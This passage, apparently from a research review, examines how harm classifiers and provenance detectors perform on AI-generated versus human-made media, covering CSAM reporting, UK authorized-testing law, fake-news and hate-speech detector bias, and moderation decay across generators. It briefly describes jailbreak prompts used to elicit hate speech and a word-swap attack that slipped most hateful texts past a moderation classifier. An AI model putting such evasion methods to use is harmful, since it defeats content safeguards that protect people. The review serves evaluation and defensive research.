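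These figures don't show what share of CSAM is AI-generated. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the video total depends partly on where IWF analysts look and what the public reports. But the rise in video suggests that a test on still images alone would miss an important part of the problem. Video is also common in reports of CSAM generally. In 2024, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) received five million more reports involving video than reports of images, according to figures cited in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025).

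The severity of the material also differs by source. In the IWF's 2025 data, 65% of AI-generated videos fell into the most serious legal category, compared with 46% of the non-AI material in the same factsheet. For AI-generated images the figures were 33% and 23%. If classifiers recognize severe abuse more easily, a classifier's overall recall could be higher on generated material even if its recall were lower at every level of severity. A fair comparison would have to report recall separately for each level.

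### Why harm and source need separate labels

For most kinds of harm, a platform mainly needs to know whether an item breaks its rules, but with CSAM, investigators also need to know whether a photograph shows a child who is being abused now. Thorn describes the search for these children as a needle-in-a-haystack problem that generated images make worse. The IWF warned in 2023 that police could spend time trying to rescue children who don't exist. It tags the AI-generated images it finds, to help police and victim identification specialists.

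A classifier with a single score can't give investigators both the harm and the source of an image. If its developer trained it to score images by how urgently a child needs help, a low score could mean a harmless picture or severe abuse imagery made with AI. A platform operating in the UK would have to remove the abuse imagery, because generated CSAM is illegal there too. With separate scores for harm and source, the platform could act on the harm score and investigators could use both.

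People should use the source score to decide which images to look at first, but they should still look at every image. Suppose investigators receive 1,000 abuse images, of which 100 are photographs and 900 are generated, and a provenance detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It moves 95 photographs and 45 generated images to the front of the queue, which saves a great deal of time, but it leaves five photographs at the back among 855 generated images. The detector's accuracy may be lower than 95% in practice, since some provenance detectors in the October 2026 audit of image generators did worse on explicit images.

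AI-generated images can also involve real children. Offenders use AI to alter ordinary photographs of children and to make new images of known victims. The factsheet mentions a webpage linking to models that reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that mixing real and synthetic material can hide where an image came from and remove details that would help identify a victim. A useful tool would therefore have to distinguish at least between untouched photographs, edited photographs and fully generated images, though even a fully generated image could show a real child's face.

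In the United States, whether an image is illegal can also depend on whether it is a photograph or computer-generated, while UK law covers both. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar, explained on the Stanford podcast that in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that only appear to show a minor. Congress then banned images "indistinguishable" from real abuse, but she doubted that this wording was constitutional. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law against many generated images, but they have to prove more.

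### Authorized testing in the UK

The legal restrictions affect tests of generators as well as classifiers. In November 2025, the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* said companies were either legally barred from testing whether their models could produce CSAM or took on significant legal risk by testing. They therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked. AISI adds that most had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

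Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June 29, 2026, could change this. It allows a minister to make regulations that protect authorized testers from prosecution for specified offenses, including making and possessing indecent images of children. Parliament must approve the regulations, which can set conditions and fees and make it an offense to break the conditions. The government doesn't appear to have made any regulations yet, so testers probably can't use this protection. AISI expects only a few organizations to receive authorization. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF.

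The Act is written for tests of generators. It covers work done "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology was made to create illegal material or could be used to create it. A test of a complete image service would also test its filters, because the result depends on whether illegal images get past them. It is much less clear that the defense would cover someone who generated images only to measure how many a separate classifier missed, or who kept them as a benchmark.

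Comparing a classifier's performance on real and AI-generated images may not require anyone to generate new ones. The IWF has already assessed and tagged thousands of AI-generated images, and it handles far more real ones. Where the law allows, a hotline could run a developer's classifier on both groups in a closed system, as in the Polish study, and publish only the recall for each group and level of severity. False-positive rates would be easier to measure because researchers can lawfully collect many of the harmless real and generated images they would need.

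## Experiments on whether classifiers respond to the source of the media

Most of the comparisons above used separate collections of human-made and generated items, which also differed in subject, style and prevalence. A few experiments keep more of the content fixed, usually by having a generator rewrite or repaint something a person made. The text experiments show that source alone can reverse a classifier's prediction when source correlates with the label in the training data. There is much less evidence for images.

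### What counts as responding to the source

A classifier has no direct access to provenance. It can only pick up traces that a generator leaves in the pixels or the wording. Provenance is a hidden feature of a classifier if its score f(x) changes with the source s while the content c, meaning everything that bears on the harm label, stays the same:

E[f(x) | c, s = generator] ≠ E[f(x) | c, s = human]

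With pairs of items, a researcher can estimate this difference by subtracting the human-made version's score from the generated version's, preferably averaging the results separately for harmful and harmless pairs. If both averages are positive and about equal, the classifier raises more false alarms on generated items but misses fewer harmful ones, and a higher threshold for generated items would restore the balance between these errors seen on human-made items. If the average is negative for harmful pairs and positive for harmless ones, the classifier is worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones when they are generated. None of the experiments on classifiers described below reports both averages.

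The simplest cause of such a difference is a link between source and harm in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on these 2,000 images:

| Training images | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 200 | 800 |
| Generated images | 900 | 100 |

A classifier that ignored content and flagged every generated image would classify 1,700 of them correctly, or 85%. Its accuracy would be only 50% on new data in which half the images from each source were harmful.

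A real classifier would use content as well. If it weighed the two kinds of evidence optimally for this training set, it would compute

odds of harm = (likelihood of the content among harmful images / likelihood among harmless images) × (odds of harm for that source)

The odds of harm based on source alone are 900/100 = 9 for generated images and 200/800 = 0.25 for photographs. An image whose content fits both labels equally well would get a 90% probability of harm if it were generated and 20% if it were a photograph. Even an image whose content is ten times more likely among harmless images than harmful ones would get 47% if generated, against 2% for a photograph. The shortcut therefore distorts predictions most when the content is ambiguous, but it can also cause false alarms on fairly innocent pictures.

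A classifier trained only on human-made media can't learn a link between source and label, because its training data contain no generated items. It can still respond to the source if generated items share some property, such as smooth texture or fluent wording, that happened to be more common under one label in the human-made data.

### Fake-news detectors and LLM-written articles

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) give the clearest demonstration of the shortcut in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They started with human-written news articles labeled true or fake in an existing dataset. They then gave ChatGPT the headline and description of each fake article and had it write a new article to match. This produced 4,084 fake articles about celebrities and 97 about politics.

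They then fine-tuned ten detectors on part of the celebrity news, using two sizes of encoder from each of five pretrained families. People wrote all the true articles in the training data and half of the fake ones, and ChatGPT wrote the other half. The cell for harmless generated items in the table above was therefore empty, so a detector could call every LLM-written article fake without making a mistake in training.

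To test whether the detectors had learned to do this, Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The table shows the percentage of each group of celebrity articles that the five larger detectors classified correctly. The last two columns show results after the researchers added paraphrased true articles to the training data.

| Detector | True, human | Fake, human | Fake, LLM | True, LLM paraphrase | Fake, human (after) | True, LLM paraphrase (after) |
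|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.9 | 78.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 84.5 | 90.7 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 70.1 | 99.4 | 52.6 | 77.9 | 89.5 |
| ELECTRA | 80.2 | 71.7 | 99.9 | 32.0 | 77.6 | 90.8 |
| ALBERT | 93.0 | 56.4 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 62.4 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.6 | 67.6 | 99.9 | 38.4 | 77.4 | 94.1 |

The near-perfect accuracy on LLM-written fakes did not carry over to paraphrased true articles. RoBERTa misclassified 76% of these as fake, compared with 19% of the human-written true articles. The paraphrases seem to have kept the content largely intact. Their similarity to the originals was 0.95 out of 1 on an automatic measure, and two of the paper's authors, who compared 100 pairs from each dataset, gave both versions nearly the same ratings for readability and credibility. Most of the change in the detectors' classifications must therefore come from ChatGPT's writing style.

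The results for political articles were less consistent. The smaller DeBERTa model correctly classified 90% of the human-written true articles and 39% of the paraphrased ones, but the larger RoBERTa model correctly classified only 30% and 26%. RoBERTa was trained on celebrity news and classified most true political articles as fake, both human-written and paraphrased, so paraphrasing could not lower its accuracy much further.

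The detectors didn't rely on source alone. They rejected about 99% of the LLM-written fakes but accepted between 24% and 58% of the true articles paraphrased by ChatGPT. If they had relied only on source, they would have accepted about 1% of both. They must have picked up some difference between the true and fake LLM articles, though not necessarily accuracy. ChatGPT paraphrased existing articles to make the true ones but invented most of the text of the fakes, which may have left differences in style or detail.

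To look for the shortcut, Su and colleagues measured features such as punctuation, word types, readability and emotional tone. LLM-written fakes differed from true human-written articles on more of these features than human-written fakes did, and the differences were larger. The researchers then trained two simpler models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, first on all the features and then without those that distinguished LLM-written fakes from human-written ones. Removing those features lowered the logistic regression's accuracy on LLM-written fakes from 95.8% to 86.5% and raised its accuracy on human-written fakes from 47.3% to 53.9%. This closed about a third of the gap between the two accuracies, and the decision tree's gap also shrank by about a third. The rest of the gap may exist because the remaining features still reveal the source in combination, or because LLM-written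 fakes really are easier to recognize.

Removing features also made the logistic regression less accurate on true human-written articles (71.5%, down from 77.1%). Adding paraphrased true articles to the training data worked much better. It raised accuracy on the paraphrases to about 90% or more for all ten detectors on the celebrity news, and accuracy on human-written fakes rose by 6 to 13 percentage points. But the published results for this method cover only those two groups, and a detector could reach the same figures by labeling too much LLM text as true and too much human-written text as fake.

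A follow-up study makes the first of these possibilities unlikely but gives some support to the second. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) trained detectors on data in which people and ChatGPT had each written half of the true articles and half of the fake ones. These detectors were most accurate on LLM-written fakes and least accurate on true human-written articles. With this remedy, detectors can still catch LLM-written fakes, it seems, but false alarms on human writing remain a weakness.

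Su, Cardie and Nakov also show that the direction of the shortcut depends on the training data. When all the true training articles came from ChatGPT and all the fake ones from people, RoBERTa caught only 4.4% of LLM-written fakes. Trained on human writing alone, it distinguished true from fake LLM articles almost as well as true from fake human ones. They still describe detectors trained on human writing as somewhat better at catching LLM-written fakes than human-written ones, but the extreme tendency to label LLM text fake appeared only when the training set included one-sided LLM examples.

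### Later tests with rewritten news

These experiments used the 2023 version of ChatGPT and small encoders that developers now often replace with LLMs. Later work doesn't support a general rule that detectors mistake LLM text for fake news. *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (2024) reports that detectors trained on genuine news and both kinds of fakes tended to mistake LLM-written fakes for genuine articles. The difference is probably due largely to how the researchers made the fakes. In one of the 2024 paper's methods, the LLM altered a reference article, whereas Su and colleagues had ChatGPT invent a story from a fake headline. An altered article keeps much of its source's structure and wording, so it is likely to look more like real reporting.

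*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) used a test closer to the paired design. Three language models paraphrased both true and fake items, and 17 detectors were run on the originals and the paraphrases. On items about COVID-19, every detector had a lower F1 on all three sets of paraphrases than on the originals. F1 fell by 0.01 to 0.05 on paraphrases by GPT and by 0.03 to 0.07 on those by Pegasus, an older model built for summarizing and rewriting text. Each set contained the same items, so the prevalence of fake items can't explain these losses.

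These losses are small compared with what Su and colleagues found, and they may not reflect a response to LLM authorship. If detectors responded to machine writing in general, every paraphraser might cause similar losses. Pegasus may instead have dropped or garbled more of the information the detectors needed. Das and Dodge also found paraphrases whose sentiment had shifted even though a standard similarity measure rated them close to the originals, so paraphrasing didn't fully preserve the content. The published scores don't separate false alarms from misses, so they don't show whether paraphrasing made items look more fake or more true.

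The detectors showed no consistent pattern on a second dataset, LIAR, where they had to sort politicians' statements into six grades of truth. Most F1 scores were between 0.20 and 0.26 even on the original statements. Random guessing would score about 0.17, so the scores had little room to fall.

Style can also shift verdicts in the other direction, making detectors more likely to classify fake news as real. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Wu, Guo and Hooi in which an LLM rewrote fake news in the style of reputable outlets. This lowered the F1 of leading detectors by up to 38%. The reputable style evidently affected those detectors' verdicts more than any general trace of LLM authorship did.

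Lai's own experiment used four recent LLMs as detectors, with no training on the task. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 wrongly called true entertainment stories fake more often than true hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently. Lai presumably used an LLM for the rewriting, in which case the experiment changed the source as well as the style. The small effect would then suggest that these models respond much less to LLM authorship than detectors did in 2023. But the models could also be more likely to call a story fake when an LLM wrote it and less likely when it reads like hard news, so that the two effects cancelled out.

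### Search engines that prefer LLM text

Research on search ranking controls content more tightly, although it doesn't concern harm. It tests dense retrievers, which are models that score how relevant a passage is to a query. To test for source bias, researchers have an LLM rewrite each passage in a collection without changing its meaning, then let the retriever choose between the two versions. A retriever unaffected by source would favor neither.

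Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 such collections. They compared the shares of the top five results that were human text and LLM text, giving more weight to higher ranks. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples labeled for relevance favored LLM text on all 14 collections, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The retrievers trained without such labels and the general-purpose retrievers had no consistent preference.

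Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, then fine-tuned three retrievers that had been trained on unlabeled data. They used MS MARCO, a large set of search queries and relevant passages. On MS MARCO, SimCSE's score fell from 0.384, a strong preference for human text, to −0.053, and Contriever's fell from 0.280 to 0.012. On two other collections, Contriever switched from favoring human text to favoring LLM text. On one of these, its ranking quality for human text went from 19.9% better than for LLM text to 25.5% worse, relative to the two scores combined.

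MS MARCO dates from 2016, before modern LLMs, so the retrievers acquired this preference from human writing. Huang and colleagues trace it to properties that the relevant passages in MS MARCO share with LLM text. Relevant passages are easier for a language model to predict than other passages in the collection and contain slightly rarer words. LLM passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. The retrievers' embeddings also shift in a similar direction, on average, from irrelevant to relevant passages as from human passages to their LLM versions. Removing the component along that direction from the embeddings reduced the bias.

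Predictability on its own explains little of the retrievers' preference for LLM passages. Its correlation with their scores was only −0.02 to −0.03, and when Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own encoders, it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. Length doesn't explain the preference either. LLM passages tend to be shorter, but the five retrievers still favored them after Huang and colleagues lengthened them.

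The same mechanism could affect harm classifiers trained only on human text. Abusive online comments may contain more slang and misspellings than harmless ones. A classifier that learned to treat clean, fluent prose as a sign of harmlessness would score polished LLM-written abuse too low. No published experiment appears to test this with matched pairs of comments.

### Why paraphrase tests are harder for hate speech

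A paraphrase test works for news because an LLM can usually restate a true article without making it false. But paraphrasing abuse can change how harmful it is, because the wording is often part of the harm. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), experts rated sentences before and after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them. Only 15.6% of the sentences rated taboo kept that rating, and 51.6% became informal. Among derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% became informal or polite.

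A toxicity classifier that gave these paraphrases lower scores would mostly be correct. To measure its response to the source, researchers would need to relabel the paraphrases and keep only the pairs whose two versions were equally harmful. The remaining pairs might not be typical, since they would overrepresent abuse that doesn't depend on particular words.

The text studies indicate that a classifier's output can depend mainly on the source when all or nearly all the LLM text in its training data has the same label. The effect was much smaller in the one fake-news study that directly examined training only on human-written text, but the work on search shows that such training can still leave a model sensitive to source. It remains largely untested whether hate-speech and toxicity classifiers respond to LLM authorship, because the HateBench comparisons didn't use matched content.

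### Style and layout in images

The closest equivalent for image harm classifiers is a small case study in UnsafeBench. Qu and colleagues made oil-painting and grid versions of 17 sexual or violent photographs. They made the oil-painting versions with Stable Diffusion at strengths from 0.1 to 0.6, and the grids ranged from 2×2 to 4×4 cells.

The researchers tested NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16, all trained on real images, on the 153 variations. Accuracy generally fell as the painting style became stronger and as the number of grid cells increased.

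The grids consist entirely of pieces of real photographs, so the errors on them show that layout alone can make these classifiers miss harmful content. Layout may well contribute to errors on generated images too, because image generators often present several results in a grid. But a person can arrange photographs in the same way, so a classifier that fails on grids is not necessarily responding to the source of the image.

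The painted versions passed through a generator, but their style also changed. If traces of the generator were the main problem, accuracy should have dropped at the lowest strength, where the picture barely changes, and then stayed roughly level. Accuracy instead declined gradually, which fits an effect of style better. This evidence isn't conclusive, because at higher strengths Stable Diffusion also redraws more of the picture and may leave more of its own traces.

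The sample is also very small, with at most 17 images at each strength, so one image changes a classifier's accuracy by about six percentage points or more.

Two additional sets of images would separate these explanations. One would consist of photographs given a painting effect with ordinary software, which changes their style without a generator. For the other, a generator would reproduce each photograph as faithfully as possible, changing the source but keeping the style. Running harmless photographs through the same steps would show whether the classifiers also raise more false alarms. No published study appears to have run these tests on harm classifiers.

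Some evidence suggests that other image models respond to the source. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, found that models that search for images matching a text query rank AI-generated images higher, and Xion and Nejdl cite a similar finding for video. CLIP, which many harm classifiers use to represent images, can perform this kind of search. But this bias doesn't show whether a harm classifier built on CLIP would score generated images too high or too low, because that depends on which labels went with similar features in its training data. The experiments on image harm classifiers therefore show that they respond to style and layout, but don't establish whether they respond to the source itself.

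### File formats and image sizes

The way researchers store files can skew even a well-matched comparison of real and generated images. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examines GenImage, a large dataset for training provenance detectors. Its photographs are JPEG files in many sizes, and JPEG compression discards some detail and leaves faint marks. The generated images are PNG files, which lose no detail in compression, and they come in only four sizes. The other five datasets the paper lists have a similar mismatch in compression.

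One experiment tested whether a detector trained to separate photographs from Midjourney images relied on marks left by JPEG compression. The detector classified 80.5% of uncompressed face photographs as real, rising to 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Photographs contain no traces of a generator for compression to destroy, so the detector must have treated the compression marks as a sign of a real photograph.

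Image size had a similar effect. Detectors did worse on photographs whose dimensions were close to those of the generated images they had trained on. The detectors resize every image to the same dimensions before analyzing it, but the effect remains because resizing leaves its own marks. After Grommelt and colleagues removed both biases from the training data, the average accuracy of two types of detector on images from other generators rose by more than 11 percentage points.

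The problem can also distort tests of detectors that need no training on such data. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector that seemed to perform better on GenImage when all the images were heavily compressed. Correcting for the difference in file format changed this trend, but large differences between generators remained. For images from BigGAN, an older generator, compression still raised the detector's AUC from 0.88 to 0.98 after the correction, so the difference in file format does not explain all the effects of compression.

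A harm classifier trained only on photographs is unlikely to associate JPEG compression marks with harm or harmlessness, since both classes contain them. The risk is greater when the training set mixes real and generated images. If a developer adds thousands of harmful generated images as PNG files to a collection of mostly harmless JPEG photographs, the classifier can learn to flag images that lack compression marks. It would score well on a test set with the same mismatch, but miss harmful generated images that a social media site had compressed. Saving every image in the same format, at comparable sizes and quality, before training or testing removes this shortcut.

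### Provenance detectors that respond to harm

The content of an image can also change how likely a provenance detector is to recognize it as AI-generated. In their audit of image generators, Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran four such detectors on the images that people had rated for harm. All four had been trained on Stable Diffusion images made from everyday captions, without explicit content. They also ran versions of three of the detectors with further training on social media images, some of them explicit. The table gives the average score, as the percentage probability that an image is AI-generated.

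| Detector | Safe | Mild | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFake | 77.9 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| SPAI | 87.6 | 88.6 | 84.9 | 79.9 |
| SPAI, social media | 81.4 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| RINE | 57.5 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 48.9 |
| RINE, social media | 74.7 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| NPR | 34.4 | 32.5 | 26.4 | 24.4 |
| NPR, social media | 60.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.1 |

Every image in this test came from a generator, so a perfect detector would score 100 at every severity level. The original detectors scored extreme images 8 to 11 points lower than safe ones, whereas the retrained versions scored them 13 to 16 points higher. Some of the variation could come from the generators, since some produced more severe images than others. But the original and retrained versions of each detector scored the same images, so the reversal must come from the additional training.

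For SPAI and RINE, nearly all the increase occurs between safe and mild images. The retrained SPAI scores 97.0 on mild images and 97.3 on extreme ones. It therefore seems to respond more to the kind of picture, such as a suggestive pose or a fight, than to how severe the harm is.

The retrained versions may have become better at recognizing explicit generated images, as Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude. They may also have learned that explicit images are usually generated, which would be the fake-news shortcut in reverse. The audit contains no explicit photographs, which could help distinguish between these explanations. A better detector would give such photographs low scores, while one that relied on the shortcut would label many of them AI-generated.

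A platform that sets a lower harm threshold for generated images than for photographs needs a provenance detector to decide which threshold applies. If the detector mistakes some of the most extreme generated images for photographs, the platform will apply the higher threshold to images that most need the lower one.

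## How performance changes from one generator to the next

New generators come out every few months, while a platform may keep the same harm classifier for years. To find out whether the classifier performs worse on newer generators' output, researchers need to keep its version and threshold fixed, give the same prompts to several generators with known release dates, and have the same people label the output under one policy. They then need to compare the classifier's recall and false-positive rate across generators.

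Generators can produce different content from the same prompts. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large usually produced broken images from complex prompts, while the multimodal LLM Janus Pro produced none from the same prompts. A classifier's scores on the two sets of images would therefore depend partly on what each set showed.

### Hate-speech detectors on six LLMs

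HateBench comes close to this design for text, because Shen and colleagues used the same prompts, labelers and detectors for all six LLMs. The table gives the detectors' macro-F1 on text from each LLM, roughly in order of release, and on human comments.

| Detector | OPT | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | Dolly2 | Baichuan2 | GPT-4 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.715 | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
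| Moderation | 0.726 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.852 | 0.899 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| TweetHate | 0.731 | 0.840 | 0.949 | 0.787 | 0.917 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| LFTW | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.892 | 0.784 | 0.895 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| HSBERT | 0.606 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.741 | 0.782 | 0.835 | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.653 | 0.773 | 0.828 | 0.676 | 0.849 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
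| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.706 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

Perspective's score falls from 0.878 on GPT-3.5 output to 0.621 on GPT-4 output, and Moderation's falls from 0.905 to 0.658. Five other detectors' scores fall by 0.12 to 0.21, but TweetHate's hardly changes, from 0.840 to 0.824. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to be less effective on output from newer LLMs.

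That conclusion is based on two models from one company. Across all six LLMs, detector scores do not steadily decline as the models get newer. Baichuan2 came out about ten months after GPT-3.5, and six of the eight detectors score higher on it than on GPT-3.5. OPT is the oldest of the six but one of the hardest for the detectors, and TweetHate and LFTW both do worse on it than on GPT-4.

Detectors generally score higher on text from the other LLMs than on human comments. Most of that advantage disappears on GPT-4 text, but only Perspective scores lower on GPT-4 text than on human comments (0.621 against 0.679).

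### False alarms on GPT-4 text

Perspective did worse on GPT-4 than on the older GPT-3.5 because it wrongly flagged more harmless responses, 53.7% of GPT-4's compared with 18.5% of GPT-3.5's. It missed slightly less hate on GPT-4. Its macro-F1 scores and the number of hateful and harmless responses from each LLM imply that it caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful responses and 94% of GPT-3.5's.

Hate was less common in GPT-4's responses, but that had little effect on this score. If Perspective had kept its GPT-3.5 error rates, it would still have reached a macro-F1 of about 0.84 on the GPT-4 set.

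Swearing probably explains most of the false alarms. Profanity appears in 53% of GPT-4's harmless responses and 17% of GPT-3.5's. A detector that flagged exactly the harmless responses containing profanity would have been right on 47% of GPT-4's and 83% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective's actual accuracy on harmless responses is within two percentage points of both figures, though the published data don't show whether the responses it flagged were the ones containing profanity.

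The jailbreak prompts included requests for profanity, which presumably produced much of the swearing. GPT-4 users who don't request profanity would get far less of it, so Perspective would presumably raise fewer false alarms. TweetHate may have kept performing well because its training data came from tweets, where people often swear without attacking anyone.

Shen and colleagues also point out that GPT-4's text is harder to read, less predictable and more varied in vocabulary than GPT-3.5's. Readability differs by more than two US school grades (12.4 against 10.0 on the Coleman-Liau index). The vocabulary difference may mean little, because they measured it as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a collection gets longer, and the GPT-3.5 collection is about 70% longer. Unfamiliar wording should also make a detector miss more hate, but this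 didn't happen with Perspective.

Perspective's recall and false-positive rate both rose on GPT-4 text, so a higher threshold might have restored some of its accuracy. The study reports no AUC that would show how much.

### The 2026 reproduction by LLM

Becker and colleagues reran Perspective on the original texts and got a hateful-class F1 of 0.933 for GPT-3.5 and 0.613 for GPT-4. The recall and false-positive rates calculated above give F1 scores of 0.932 and 0.614, so Perspective seems to have behaved almost identically in both studies.

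The drop looks larger here than in the original study because F1 for the hateful class depends more on prevalence, and hateful responses are much rarer in the GPT-4 set than in the GPT-3.5 set. If Perspective had made errors at its average rates on both sets, its F1 would still have fallen from 0.89 to 0.73, about half of the observed drop.

The reproduction also gives much lower scores for Baichuan2, with Perspective at 0.709, compared with a macro-F1 of 0.855 in the original study. The Baichuan2 set is close to balanced, so the two kinds of F1 should nearly agree. Perspective's F1 on the whole dataset also hardly changed, which is unlikely if its score fell that much on about a fifth of the texts. The breakdown may contain an error. Taken at face value, it would make detectors seem to decline steadily after GPT-3.5.

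### LLMs that wrote no hate speech

In the reproduction, GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and the current GPT-4 wrote no hate speech, so the only errors a classifier can make on their non-refusal responses (315, 316 and 699, respectively) are false alarms. Mistral-Instruct wrote 1,253 hateful responses, about a quarter of the new dataset's total.

F1 is a poor measure of a detector's performance on text from a model that produces nothing hateful. If all 1,000 texts are harmless, a detector that wrongly flags 100 of them is still right 90% of the time.

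F1 (harmless) = 2 × 900 / (2 × 900 + 100) = 0.947

F1 (hateful) = 0, because the detector has no correct flags

Macro-F1 = (0.947 + 0) / 2 = 0.47

A detector that classified about 90% of each class correctly would have a macro-F1 of 0.90 on a balanced set. A researcher who compared this with its macro-F1 on a set with no hateful examples would see a sharp drop, even though the false-positive rate was 10% on both sets. The reproduction used F1 for the hateful class alone, which would be 0 on the second set if the detector raised any false alarms. If it raised none, F1 would be 0 divided by 0, and the reported value would depend on the software's convention.

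Becker and colleagues say that detectors still do significantly worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5" than on GPT-3.5. But they don't publish separate scores for the three LLMs they added. They break down results by LLM only for the original six, and their scores for the new dataset combine all nine. They therefore show no evidence for the claim about GPT-5, and if the claim rests on F1, it could be an artifact of the missing hateful texts.

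The pooled precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that 44% of the texts were hateful when Perspective was the detector and 55% when HSBERT was, even though both should have scored the same texts. Small differences between detectors on the new dataset are therefore unreliable.

The 315 responses from GPT-5-nano would be enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 10% from the 54% that Perspective had on the original GPT-4 texts. Recall matters more for permissive models such as Mistral-Instruct, because people who want to mass-produce abuse will choose a model that generates it.

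The study also shows why a product name isn't enough to identify a generator. Becker and colleagues used the same service names for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the original study, but hateful responses fell from 1,079 to 455 for GPT-3.5 and from 321 to none for GPT-4, partly because jailbreaks had stopped working. The switch to an LLM judge can't explain the fall to zero, since the judge tended to label too many texts hateful.

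### From text-moderation to omni-moderation

OpenAI has also updated its moderation classifier, but the newer model, omni-moderation, did no better than the older text-moderation on the same original HateBench texts. Becker and colleagues report an F1 of 0.838 for both, though their precision and recall figures for the older model imply 0.846. Across individual LLMs, the change in F1 ranges from a loss of 0.015 on GPT-4's texts to a gain of 0.007 on OPT's.

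On the new dataset, omni-moderation scores 0.891 and text-moderation 0.824, but using an OpenAI model as judge may have inflated the gain. The update seems to have helped somewhat against text altered to avoid detection. An attack that swapped words but kept the names of identity groups got 82.5% of 120 hateful texts past omni-moderation, compared with 95.5% for the older model. However, six of those texts had already escaped the older model unaltered.

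### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (October 2022), 2.1 (December 2022) and XL (July 2023). They gave each version the same 1,334 prompts, most of them sexual, and made ten images per prompt. The Stable Diffusion filter flagged 20.9% of the images from version 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from XL. Wu and colleagues conclude that the generator became safer.

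The share of images that a classifier flags depends on three quantities, the prevalence of harm π, recall r and the false-positive rate f:

share flagged = πr + (1 − π)f

If 20% of the images from every version of a generator were harmful and the classifier raised no false alarms, a drop in recall from 90% to 50% between versions would lower the share of images flagged from 18% to 10%. The generator would look safer even though the share of harmful images had not changed.

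Wu and colleagues checked the filter against human labels on a smaller set. Two of them labeled 2,250 images, 750 from each version, and discarded those they disagreed on, which left 295 unsafe and 1,697 safe images. The filter matched the human labels on 80.2% of these images and MultiHeaded on 74.3%, both below the 85.2% that would result from labeling every image safe.

These figures imply that the filter caught at most 78 of the 295 unsafe images, and that more than two-thirds of the images it flagged were safe. Some misses are expected, because the filter covers only sexual concepts while the labels cover five kinds of harm. But with so many misses and false alarms, a fall in the share of images flagged could come from fewer harmful images, lower recall or fewer false alarms.

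Other evidence suggests that the generator really improved. Its developers filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.1. Wu and colleagues looked at images from prompts whose flagged share had dropped sharply and saw nudity gradually disappear. But they chose these prompts using the filter's results, so this check doesn't show how many harmful images the filter missed for other prompts. The size of the improvement is uncertain. On the smaller set, the share of images flagged by the filter fell by 63% from version 1.5 to XL, while the share flagged by MultiHeaded fell by 38%.

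The labeled images come from all three versions, so they could provide a direct test of decay, but the published accuracy figures pool the versions. Splitting the images by version would leave about 100 unsafe images for each, enough to detect a large change in recall.

Differences in accuracy between studies don't reliably show how performance changes from one generator to the next, because the share of unsafe images can also differ. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* used newer generators and found that the filter matched human labels on 59.0% of images, down from 80.2% on the older sample, while MultiHeaded stayed almost level at 73.5%. The filter's drop could be due to a higher share of unsafe images in the newer sample. A filter that caught 26% of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones would score about 80% on the older sample and 59% on a sample in which nearly half the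 images were unsafe.

### Five generators in the October 2026 audit

The audit by Giakoumoglou and colleagues allows a rough comparison of its five generators. For each generator, the table shows the percentage of images in which people found violence, based on 50 images per type of prompt, and the percentage of a larger set that each tool flagged as violent.

| Generator | Gore prompts: people | OpenAI | Rekognition | Self-harm prompts: people | OpenAI | Rekognition |
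|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
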